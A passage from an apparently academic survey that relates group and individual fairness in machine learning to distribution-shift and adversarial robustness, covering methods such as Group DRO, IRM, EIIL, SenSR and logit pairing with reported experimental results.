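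This protects an unrecorded group because the opponent could turn the whole population into that group alone, by multiplying each member's weight by $1/\alpha_k$ and setting everyone else's to zero. If the budget permits this reweighting, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the group's own loss. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that $r=(1/\alpha_k-1)^2$ is sufficient for this guarantee. A developer who wants to protect every group that makes up at least a fifth of users would set $r=16$, without needing to know who belongs to which group.

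The same budget also allows many reweightings unrelated to groups, which can make the guarantee very loose. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of group A, which has 80% of the users, and 50% of group B, which has the other 20%. Its overall error rate is 18%. If the loss counts mistakes, moving all the weight onto the mistakes in both groups needs a budget of only $1/0.18-1$, or about 4.6. With a budget of 16, the worst-case error is therefore 100%, a valid but useless upper bound on group B's 50%. Even a budget of $1/\alpha-1=4$, which is enough to cover any group with 20% of the users, gives a bound of about 95%.

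Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is tighter when losses differ more between groups than within them. Developers also train with graded losses that are less extreme than a count of mistakes. But DRO can still weight noisy outliers heavily. Creager and colleagues describe a variant, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), in which a second model computes the weights. This model can't single out individual examples as freely, which reduces the problem.

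Hashimoto and colleagues also show that an unfair model can cause a distribution shift. Suppose the fraction of a group's users who leave a service each month equals the service's error rate for that group, and 100 new users from each group join every month. The size of each group then settles at 100 divided by its error rate, which is 1,000 users for a group with a 10% error rate and about 333 for a group with a 30% error rate. The second group makes up only a quarter of all users, even though it supplies half of the new ones, so training the next model on these users' data puts less weight on that group's errors.

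This can happen even if the service starts out fair. In a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users each, the first model was about equally accurate for both. Small random differences in accuracy then grew with each retraining, and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared. DRO prevented this in examples where ordinary training failed. It also improved minority users' satisfaction in an experiment on text autocomplete with online workers.

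### Using the groups when they are known

If the developer knows the groups, the opponent does not need to choose a weight for each example. Group DRO gives every member of a group the same weight. Writing $R^e$ for the average loss in group $e$ and $g(e)$ for the group's share of the total weight, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \sum_e g(e)\,R^e(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_e R^e(\theta)$$

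The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the worst group. In the example above, the worst-case error is now exactly group B's 50%. The opponent can no longer put extra weight on scattered mistakes in group A without also putting it on the rest of that group.

Creager and colleagues credit Sagawa and colleagues (2020) with making this work for deep networks, using an algorithm that adjusts each group's weight throughout training. One of the problems Sagawa and colleagues tested it on was Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures that place a bird from one photograph on a background from another. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, so the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Only 184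 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land.

In Creager and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test pictures but only 60.3% on the worst group. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group to 84.6% and lowered the average to 96.6%. Each group combines a kind of bird with a background, so none is demographic, but the same algorithm could run unchanged on groups defined by sex or race.

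### Features that mean the same thing everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is based on a different idea. The model should use only features that have the same relationship to the label in every environment. Formally, for any value $h$ of the representation and any two environments,

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]$$

The standard illustration is Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a model that reads the digits perfectly is right only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it predicts the label better than shape does, and ordinary training uses it. But a green digit has a different chance of being high in each environment, so colour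 violates the condition, while shape satisfies it. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Creager and colleagues report a test accuracy of 13.8% for ordinary training and 65.5% for IRM.

In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the loss in each environment:

$$\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|_{w=1}$$

The gradient measures whether scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. A model that relies on colour is overconfident where colour is less reliable and underconfident where it is more reliable, so no single scale minimises the loss in both environments.

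This becomes a fairness criterion when the environments are demographic groups and $\Phi(x)$ is a credit score. The condition then requires applicants with the same score to repay at the same rate in every group, which is called group sufficiency. Calibration also requires that rate to match the score. Creager and colleagues point out that the IRM penalty reduces violations of group sufficiency when the representation is a single score. They also cite a theoretical result that ordinary training already tends to satisfy group sufficiency for a class of simple models, although the result doesn't cover neural networks.

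### Inferring the environments

IRM and Group DRO both need environment or group labels. Creager and colleagues' method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), is designed to work without them by using the mistakes of an ordinary model.

The developer first trains a reference model in the usual way and freezes it. A second procedure then divides the training examples into two artificial environments. It gives each example a probability of belonging to the first environment and adjusts these probabilities to maximize the IRM penalty for the reference model. The aim is to find the division under which the features the reference model uses are least consistent. Finally, the developer trains a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments, using either IRM or Group DRO.

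Suppose the reference model for Waterbirds uses only the background. This feature is least consistent across environments when every picture with a matching background is in one environment and every picture with a misleading background is in the other. Water then always indicates a waterbird in the first environment and a landbird in the second. To do well in both, a new model has to use the bird instead of the background. In the experiment, EIIL put most of the pictures with misleading backgrounds in the same environment, even though it had no background labels.

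On Coloured MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy, slightly higher than IRM with the original environment labels. The original environments differ only in how often colour agrees with the label (80% or 90% of the time), whereas EIIL can put all the examples where they agree in one environment and all those where they disagree in another. The table gives the accuracy for the other main results.

| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | Adult-Confounded |
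|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 61.6 | 31.1 |
| ARL | – | – | – | – | 61.3 |
| EIIL | 96.9 | 78.7 | 90.5 | 67.0 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO with group labels | 96.6 | 84.6 | 89.0 | 69.8 | – |

On Waterbirds, EIIL achieved about three quarters of the improvement that Group DRO achieved with group labels. This is good evidence that a method inspired by fairness research can help when a model relies on a spurious cue. EIIL worked best with a reference model trained for only one pass through the data. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks rely most on easy cues such as the background early in training, which makes the two environments easier to find.

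The CivilComments result looks more relevant to fairness but is harder to interpret. The task is to recognise toxic online comments, and ordinary models do badly on comments that mention certain identity groups. EIIL had no group labels during training, but Creager and colleagues tuned every method using worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels. This tuning selected a reference model that gave every comment the same answer, so its mistakes were all the comments in the other class. EIIL therefore reduced to Group DRO with toxic and non-toxic comments as the two groups. It improved worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points without discovering anything about identity. A developer might get much of this benefit by balancing the two classes in the training data.

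Adult-Confounded is an altered version of US census records from 1994, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Creager and colleagues resampled the records so that 94% of men and 6% of women in the training data had high incomes, and reversed these figures in the test data. A model that inferred sex and predicted income from it would do very well in training and very badly in the test. EIIL's 78.8% shows that it relied much less on this shortcut than ordinary training did. But the shift is far more extreme than any a lender would expect, and Creager and colleagues used up to 20 evaluations on the test data to choose each method's settings. They accept that this makes all the scores too optimistic, though they think the ranking of the methods is still informative.

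EIIL can also make a model worse. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels in Coloured MNIST to below 10%, shape became the better predictor in training, and the reference model used it. EIIL then built environments in which shape predicted the label inconsistently, so the new model learned to avoid the feature it should have used. Without labels for the environments, EIIL cannot distinguish a shortcut from a good feature, so it depends on the reference model having learned the shortcut.

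### Simpler methods are hard to beat

Results like these were less impressive once researchers tuned ordinary training with the same care. Creager and colleagues cite a large image classification study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), which found that neither IRM nor other invariant learners consistently outperformed ordinary training when the researchers chose every method's settings by the same rules. These rules matter because developers normally choose settings using held-back data that resemble the test data. Under distribution shift, such data may not exist, and an experimenter who tunes on the test environment gives the method information that a real user would lack.

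Farnadi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and add that adapting an ordinary model's features may be enough if some data from the new environment are available. One such method is last-layer retraining, in which the developer keeps the network's existing features and refits only the final layer, which combines them into a prediction. This can work if the network has learned to recognise both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight.

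Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 methods, including IRM and Group DRO, on 168 pairs of training and test data. Simple data augmentations, such as rotating the training images or changing their colours, performed best overall. Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with others, which is more encouraging than D'Amour and colleagues' finding that scores on different stress tests were usually only weakly correlated. The two results are compatible because Jeon and colleagues compared different training methods, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that differed mostly in their random seeds. Jeon and colleagues measured accuracy under shift, but not whether gaps between demographic groups shrank.

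These comparisons weaken the case for particular algorithms more than the case for a correspondence between group fairness and robustness to distribution shift. If balancing the data or refitting one layer protects a model from a misleading background, it may also help when the misleading feature is a person's sex. The simple methods held up well in the comparisons, so a fairness researcher borrowing a method from robustness research should try them first.

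### Raising the worst group or closing the gap

Group DRO and equal accuracy can favour different models, though they are often treated as two versions of the same goal. Suppose a hospital can choose between three models, and 80% of its patients belong to group A.

| | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 90% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 88% |
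| Model 3 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |

Ordinary training would choose model 1, and Group DRO would choose model 2 if its loss ranked the models as accuracy does. A strict requirement of equal accuracy would rule out everything except model 3, which is worse than model 2 for both groups. Farnadi and colleagues call this possibility "unnecessary harm". If a fourth model were right for 99% of group A and 81% of group B, Group DRO would choose it over model 2, even though the gap between the groups would grow from 10 points to 18.

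Which of the two goals is right depends on the application. Few patients would want a less accurate diagnosis for the sake of equality. But when a bank has a limited number of loans to give, applicants compete for them, and a large gap between groups may matter even if the worst-off group is doing better than before.

The difference becomes greater if one group's outcomes are harder to predict. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes between a model's bias in each environment and its total error, which also includes variation that the model can't explain. Suppose group B's incomes are so irregular that no model could predict repayment correctly for more than 75% of its members. Group DRO might keep giving weight to group B long after the model had learned all it could about it. Equal accuracy would require the bank to make avoidable mistakes about group A. Calibration would require neither,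 because the model's predicted probabilities for group B can reflect the uncertainty.

### When only the mix of groups changes

Recent theory has made parts of the correspondence exact. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness as stability: a model is fair if its predictions don't change much when the population changes in a specified way. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the rates at which a model approves members of two groups, and let $\pi$ be the second group's share of the population. The overall approval rate is

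$$P(\pi)=r_0+\pi\,(r_1-r_0)$$

If the model approves 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1. This fall equals the gap in approval rates, so the model satisfies demographic parity only if the overall rate is the same for every mix. Taturyan and colleagues prove a similar result for equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that concerns people with a positive true outcome. Individual fairness also fits their definition, as stability under small changes to a person's data.

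The result is useful because a developer who achieves demographic parity knows that the overall rate of positive predictions will stay the same in future populations, without having to predict their group composition. But this doesn't make the predictions accurate. A bank that approves half of each group at random will approve half of any population, though its decisions will be useless. The result also assumes that only the groups' shares of the population change, while the makeup of each group stays the same.

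Li and Zhang address environments absent from the training data. Their method, FAIRM, selects features whose relationship to the outcome is the same in all the training environments, then finds the most accurate model that uses only those features. They prove that, under certain conditions, this model has both the best possible worst-case error and perfect multicalibration, so robustness and fairness would improve together. Perfect multicalibration means that in every environment, the average outcome for people with a given score equals that score.

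The conditions are demanding. The training environments must be diverse enough to expose every feature that is unreliable anywhere. FAIRM also requires the chosen features themselves to vary in the same way in every environment. If two groups had different incomes, a lender using the linear version of the method would usually have to discard income, even if it reliably predicted repayment in both groups. Li and Zhang tested the method on synthetic data and handwritten digits, so it is not yet known how often real populations come close to meeting these conditions.

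*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two kinds of connection between distribution shift and safety goals such as fairness. In the weaker kind, a method for a particular shift also serves a safety goal, but this does not imply the reverse. In the stronger kind, the definitions are close enough that researchers can translate each problem into the other and adapt methods both ways. Taturyan and colleagues' identity is of the stronger kind, but only for changes in the mix of groups.

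Mehta claims a much broader equivalence, but the evidence for it is unreliable. The single-author preprint switches from face photographs to census data without explanation, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. With ordinary training, Mehta reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for the photographs and 71.2% for the census data, a difference of 24 points. Elsewhere, Mehta reports an observed difference of 3.7 points for the same pair and treats it as confirming the theory. Until someone reproduces these experiments, they shouldn't count as evidence that methods transfer between fairness and robustness.

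### Does fairness survive a move to another hospital?

Group fairness and robustness to distribution shift are different problems, because a model that is fair in one hospital may not be fair in the next. For example, a hypothetical pneumonia model detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, regardless of the patient's sex. In the hospital that developed it, 80% of cases are severe among both men and women, so the model detects 90% of cases in each group.

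A second hospital treats many more women, but the proportion of severe cases in each group is the same. The model still detects 90% of cases in each group, as Taturyan and colleagues' result implies. In a third hospital, women tend to come in earlier, and only 40% of those who are ill have severe pneumonia. The model now detects 80% of ill women and still 90% of ill men, so it no longer satisfies equal opportunity, even though its detection rate for each type of case has not changed.

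Other changes leave equal opportunity intact but damage calibration. Suppose the model detects 90% of ill patients in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If half of the patients tested are ill, 90% of those it flags have pneumonia. If the hospital starts to screen women routinely and only one woman in ten is ill, half of the women it flags will be healthy. The error rates still satisfy equalized odds, but a doctor who trusts a positive result equally for men and women will now treat many healthy women. A hospital therefore needs to know both which kind of fairness the developers achieved and what has changed before it can expect the model to remain fair.

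Farnadi and colleagues warn that fair representations can fail under distribution shift. They report that combining fair training with DRO helps, but that most of the studies used simulated shifts. They also cite a 2022 study by Schrouff, Harris and colleagues of cases where fairness failed to transfer in real medical settings. Tests on the original population may not reliably predict performance elsewhere, as with D'Amour and colleagues' eye-pressure models.

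Research on robustness can at least help developers state the problem precisely. Farnadi and colleagues give the example of a developer who says the data are biased and the team should collect more. The developer could say more exactly that the model has to handle a change in who the patients are, that the relationship between symptoms and disease is the same for everyone, and that the team therefore needs more examples of the patients it has rarely seen. Each part can be checked. If the relationship between symptoms and disease differs in the new hospital, more data from the old one won't solve the problem.

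Some unfairness doesn't involve a shift. Creager and colleagues warn that better algorithms may be unable to undo a bad choice of what to predict. Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients who most need care, but trains its model to predict how much their care will cost. If one group has poorer access to treatment, its members' care will cost less than that of equally ill patients in other groups. Even if the model predicted costs accurately for every group in every hospital, hospitals that used it to allocate care would still miss some of the patients who most need it.

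The most direct safeguard is to measure fairness again after the move, but this is difficult for small groups. If the third hospital has records of 50 ill men and 50 ill women, its estimate of a true 10-point gap in detection would have a standard error of about 7 points. The hospital could easily see no gap, or one twice as large. With 500 ill patients of each sex, the standard error would fall to about 2 points, but a small hospital might need years to collect that many confirmed cases.

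## Does resistance to small input changes make a model fairer?

Group fairness resembles robustness to distribution shift because both concern a model's behaviour across populations. Individual fairness is closer to adversarial robustness because both concern its behaviour on similar inputs. If a bank's model gives the same answer when someone alters an application slightly, it may also give the same answer to two applicants who differ slightly, depending on what counts as a slight difference.

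### Two conditions and two distances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle that similar people should receive similar outputs into an inequality. In its usual form, with a constant $L$ that their own version omits, it is

$$D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\;\le\;L\,d(x,x')\qquad\text{for all people } x \text{ and } x'$$

Here $d$ measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, and $D$ measures how differently the model treats them. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly the output can change as the input changes. Dwork and colleagues let the model make its decision at random, so $f(x)$ gives the probability of each decision. If $L=1$ and two applicants are 0.05 apart, a model that approves the first with probability 70% must approve the second with probability between 65% and 75%.

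The decisions are randomized because a model without randomness can only treat two people identically ($D=0$) or as differently as possible ($D=1$). With $L=1$, such a model would have to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart. A lender with a fixed income threshold breaks this rule by giving different answers to applicants just above and just below the threshold.

The condition for adversarial robustness looks similar:

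$$f(x')=f(x)\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon$$

This condition stops applying beyond a distance of $\epsilon$, while the fairness condition weakens gradually with distance. Adversarial training also requires the answer to be correct, whereas a bank could satisfy the fairness condition alone by refusing every applicant. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the fairness condition, and show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find it.

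The robustness and fairness conditions differ mainly in how they measure distance. Suppose a lender records income in units of $10,000 and gender as 0 or 1. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, a man and a woman with the same income are 1 apart, the same distance as two men whose incomes differ by $10,000. A model could resist every change smaller than 0.1 and still approve every man and refuse every woman. A distance designed for fairness would put the man and the woman 0 apart, and the inequality would then require the model to treat them identically for any value of $L$.

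Even with a good distance, individual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when $L=1$ and no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in approval rates that the condition allows equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for it to match the other. In one of their examples, 90% of a minority but only 10% of the majority belong to a cluster of people with low credit scores. If people are 0 apart within a cluster and 1 apart across clusters, 80% of the minority would have to move a distance of 1. A lender could therefore approve the majority at a rate 80 percentage points higher while treating similar people alike.

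### Training against changes of gender and race

In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) adapt adversarial training to individual fairness. They compare their approach to studies that change the names on CVs to check whether applicants with typically African-American names do worse. Their method, SenSR, automatically searches for changes of this kind and trains the model on the altered inputs.

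It treats each person's record as a point in space and uses the distance

$$d(x,x')^2=(x-x')^\top\,\Sigma\,(x-x')$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ removes any difference along a chosen set of "sensitive directions". To predict incomes from census records, Yurochkin and colleagues used three directions: recorded gender, recorded race, and a combination of other features that predicts gender. The third is there because a model can infer gender from details such as occupation. Training then repeats four steps:

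1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each example $(x_i,y_i)$, search for the point $x$ that maximises $\ell(f(x),y_i)-\lambda\,d(x,x_i)^2$. Moving along a sensitive direction costs nothing, while any other movement costs $\lambda$ times its squared distance.
3. Compare the average squared distance with a budget $\epsilon$. Raise the price $\lambda$ if the search has moved the examples too far, and lower it if they have moved less than the budget allows.
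4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the moved examples, keeping their original labels.

This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, but the opponent moves the examples instead of reweighting them. Because the labels stay the same, the model can't get a low loss by treating everyone equally badly.

Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small network to classify words such as "smart" and "anxiety" as positive or negative. It was 95% accurate, but when they gave it people's names, it scored names typical of white Americans an average of 7.01 higher than names typical of African Americans. If the scores are log-odds, the odds of a positive label were about 1,100 times higher for the white names. SenSR reduced the gap to 0.30, a factor of about 1.35, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. It learned the sensitive directions from a list of popular baby names that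 had no race or gender labels.

A second version used the test names as sensitive directions. It reduced the race gap further, to 0.11, but did worse on a comparison that involved no names. The ordinary network's scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" differed by 4.10. Training on the baby names reduced the difference to 0.23, but training on the test names reduced it only to 1.11, so a model can evidently overfit to a fairness test.

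SenSR reduced accuracy more in the census experiment. Balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight, fell from 82.9% with ordinary training to 78.9% with SenSR. To test individual fairness, Yurochkin and colleagues copied each record, changed only whether the person was a husband or a wife, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. It did for 84.8% of people with ordinary training and 93.4% with SenSR, although the sensitive directions did not explicitly include this feature. A rival method designed for group fairness roughly halved the largest gap between men and women in how often the model identified an income class correctly. But it also reduced this consistency to 80.7%, so improving group fairness can make individual fairness worse.

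Yurochkin and colleagues prove that, given enough data, SenSR finds a nearly fair and accurate model if the developer's class of models contains one. The guarantee applies to the average loss, so the model could still treat a few people very differently from similar people. The proof also includes a term for errors in the distance, which more training examples reduce only if they also improve the distance.

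### Changing one word

For text, the set of permitted changes can be a short list of word swaps. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) studied a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, probably because "gay" often appears in toxic comments in the training data, which makes it a spurious cue.

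Their criterion, counterfactual token fairness, requires

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{for every } x'\in\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ contains the versions of comment $x$ in which one identity term replaces another. To train a model to meet it, Garg and colleagues adapted a defence against adversarial examples called logit pairing. For each comment, they pick a random swap $x'$ and minimise

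$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big|g(x)-g(x')\big|$$

where $g$ is the model's output as log-odds. A probability of 98% corresponds to log-odds of about 3.9, and 2% to about −3.9, so the penalty for this pair of sentences is initially about $7.8\lambda$. Training reduces it by bringing the two scores together, while the first term encourages them to meet at a value that fits the labels.

The table compares this method with two simpler ones. "Blindness" replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, and augmentation adds copies of comments with swapped identity terms to the training data, keeping the original labels. The last two columns give the average difference in score between non-toxic comments and their swapped versions.

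| | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing ($\lambda=5$) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Blindness gives both harmless sentences the same score, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would flag them as toxic. Logit pairing classifies both correctly. It nearly eliminated the gap for the 35 identity terms used in training but reduced it only slightly for 12 others. A model that has learned to ignore certain changes may still respond to similar ones that were not used in training.

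Logit pairing hardly changed overall performance but had a mixed effect on equalized odds. The average gap between identity groups in how often the model cleared harmless comments fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but the gap in how often it caught toxic comments rose from 8.2 to 11.2 points.

Swapping one word also produces odd sentences when a comment refers to an identity more than once. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church", whose natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity terms.

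### Who decides which people are similar?

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change a model's answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a model that scores them equally will either miss the first or wrongly flag the second. Garg and colleagues found 83 comments that the ordinary model classified correctly and the logit-pairing model did not. For 27 of these, one author judged that changing the identity term should have changed the answer. The team also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but the model still learned to ignore identity terms in toxic ones.

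We cannot identify these cases from the mathematics alone, because the Lipschitz condition works with any distance measure. If the distance between every two people is 0, the model must treat everyone identically, and if all the distances are large, the condition allows almost any treatment. Every useful distance measure lies between these extremes, and the condition gives no basis for choosing among them.

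Choosing a distance can be hard, as in university admissions. Suppose two applicants have the same exam score, but one attended a much poorer school. A distance based on scores treats them as equals. Dwork and colleagues describe an alternative that compares the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group with the strongest from other groups, on the grounds that scores don't fully reflect potential. They associate this approach with affirmative action. An algorithm can enforce either distance but cannot determine which is fairer, so they want the distance to be public and open to challenge. They expect that a regulator or civil rights organisation will often propose it.

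Even when a method learns the distance from data, someone has to decide which features the model may use, as with the borrowers' postcodes. For the census records, SenSR's third direction combines whatever features predict gender. If women in the data work fewer hours, the method will partly ignore differences in hours, although hours also affect income.

### What adversarial training did to cats

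Ordinary adversarial training involves no such decision, since it protects against any sufficiently small change. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that this training can affect some classes much more than others. They used CIFAR10, which has the same number of photographs in each of its ten classes, so a shortage of examples could not explain the differences. The table gives error rates in per cent.

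| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy most for images of cats, which also gained the least protection from it. (Xu and colleagues' error rates for cats differ by up to two percentage points from one part of their paper to another.) They found similar patterns with another network, another dataset and other defences. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports that adversarial training seems to widen the gaps between classes, and attributes the gaps partly to similarities between the classes' features.

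The size of the effect depends on the measure. The gap in error rate between cats and cars on unaltered images grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but the error rate roughly tripled for both. Adversarial training usually lowers average accuracy, so the wider gap might only reflect a generally worse model. Xu and colleagues raised this possibility and built a simple mathematical example to test it.

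In the example, two equally common classes follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional version, the compact class could have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The threshold with the lowest average error would then be about −0.34, which misclassifies 4.9% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class.

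Now suppose an attacker can move every example by 1 towards the other class. The best threshold under attack is the one that would be best if the means were −1 and 1, which is about 0.24. A shift of 1 is a full standard deviation for the compact class but only half of one for the spread-out class, so moving the threshold away from the compact class prevents more mistakes than it causes. On unaltered examples, this threshold lowers the compact class's error rate to 1.3% and raises the spread-out class's to 18.9%, while the average rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%. Protecting the compact class therefore causes more errors in the spread-out class, and the gap between them widens on any measure.

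This explanation is less certain for the cat class in CIFAR10, because a deep network can do much more than move a threshold. But the example shows that minimising the average error under attack can by itself widen the gap between classes.

### Protecting the worst class

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair-Robust-Learning, splits each class's error under attack into the standard error on unaltered images and the boundary error, which counts images that the model classifies correctly until someone attacks them. It starts with an adversarially trained model and measures both errors for each class on held-out images. If either of a class's errors exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, the next round of training gives that error more weight.

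Extra weight reduced standard errors but not boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues increased the weight on the boundary error for deer, that error fell but the standard error rose, so they added a second adjustment, which trains the network against larger changes to images of the vulnerable class. The table gives error rates in per cent on CIFAR10 with a tolerance of 5 points.

| | Average, unaltered | Worst class, unaltered | Average, under attack | Worst class, under attack |
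|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5 | 33.8 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| Extra weight only | 16.0 | 22.5 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| Larger changes only | 16.9 | 24.9 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| Both | 17.0 | 26.8 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

The combined method improved results for the worst class considerably, though attacks on that class still succeeded more than two thirds of the time. On photographs of house numbers, the method even reduced the average error on unaltered images from 9.4% to 7.7%. However, Sun, Xu and colleagues object in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* that the method worsens performance on the better classes, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports that reweighting classes lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

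Training against larger changes makes robustness more uneven across classes. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks to resist changes of up to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, and attacked them all with changes of 16. For one network, average accuracy under attack rose from 28.9% with the smallest training changes to 41.3% with the largest. Accuracy on ships rose from 34.2% to 62.4%, but accuracy on cats fell from 12.0% to 7.8%.

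Ma and colleagues measure unfairness mainly by the variance in accuracy between classes, which rose with the size of the training changes for every network and attack they tried. Some of these increases are weak evidence about fairness, because under the strongest attacks, networks trained on small changes failed on nearly every image, leaving little room for classes to differ. The fall in accuracy on cats is stronger evidence. Adding a penalty on this variance helped only modestly. With training changes of 16, it reduced the variance for another network from 0.0352 to 0.0332 under a simple attack, without lowering average accuracy.

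Researchers were still working on these gaps in 2025. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes several remedies, including setting the training configuration separately for each class and focusing on the worst class. It also describes *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), which trains against the worst-case mix of classes, much as Group DRO does with groups. *DAFA* (2024) also takes account of which classes resemble each other, and cats are again the worst class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) starts from the same problem.

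### Object classes and groups of people

Unequal error rates across object classes, such as cats and cars, differ from those across groups of people. An object class is the answer the model has to predict, while race or gender is an attribute of a person that doesn't determine the correct answer. A model can therefore have very different error rates for different answers and still satisfy equalized odds, as long as each error rate is the same in every group.

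Differences in error rates between classes can still affect groups unequally. Suppose a medical model misses 5% of cases of an easy disease and 35% of cases of a hard one. If the hard disease accounts for 20% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, the model misses 11% of all cases in group A and 23% in group B. If adversarial training doubled the error rate for the hard disease alone, these figures would rise to 18% and 44%. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face recognition system might protect ethnic groups unequally, but they experimented only on images of objects and digits.

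In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) compared groups of people, using models with ordinary training. They measured how far each person's photograph is from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. A group suffers from "robustness bias" if its members are much closer to the boundary than other people. In one of their illustrations, a model classifies everyone correctly, so an audit of accuracy would find nothing wrong, but an attacker limited to input changes of a fixed size can change the answer for 70% of one group and only 30% of the other.

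For deep networks, the exact distance to the boundary is too hard to calculate. Nanda and colleagues therefore estimated it from above, using the smallest successful attack they could find, and from below, using a method that certifies a radius within which the answer is very unlikely to change. They applied both methods to networks that estimate people's age group from a photograph, though they consider this task flawed. Every network was less robust on photographs of Black people than on other photographs, whereas the results for some age groups varied between networks.

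The measurements have limits. In a simple model for which Nanda and colleagues could calculate distances exactly, estimates from attacks identified the direction of the bias correctly for 83% of the groups and classes, and estimates from certified radii for only 67%. The networks had ordinary training, so the study also can't show whether adversarial training would have narrowed or widened the racial gap. It does establish that an attacker can exploit some groups more easily than others. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) goes further by studying attacks that target group fairness as well as accuracy.

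All these experiments used models that choose from a fixed set of answers, so they are weak evidence about language models that write free text, which have no fixed classes whose error rates one could compare. Word swaps are easier to adapt, because a developer could send the same request for career advice under several names and compare the replies. But the developer would have to decide when two replies are similar enough, so choosing $D$, like choosing $d$, would require judgement.

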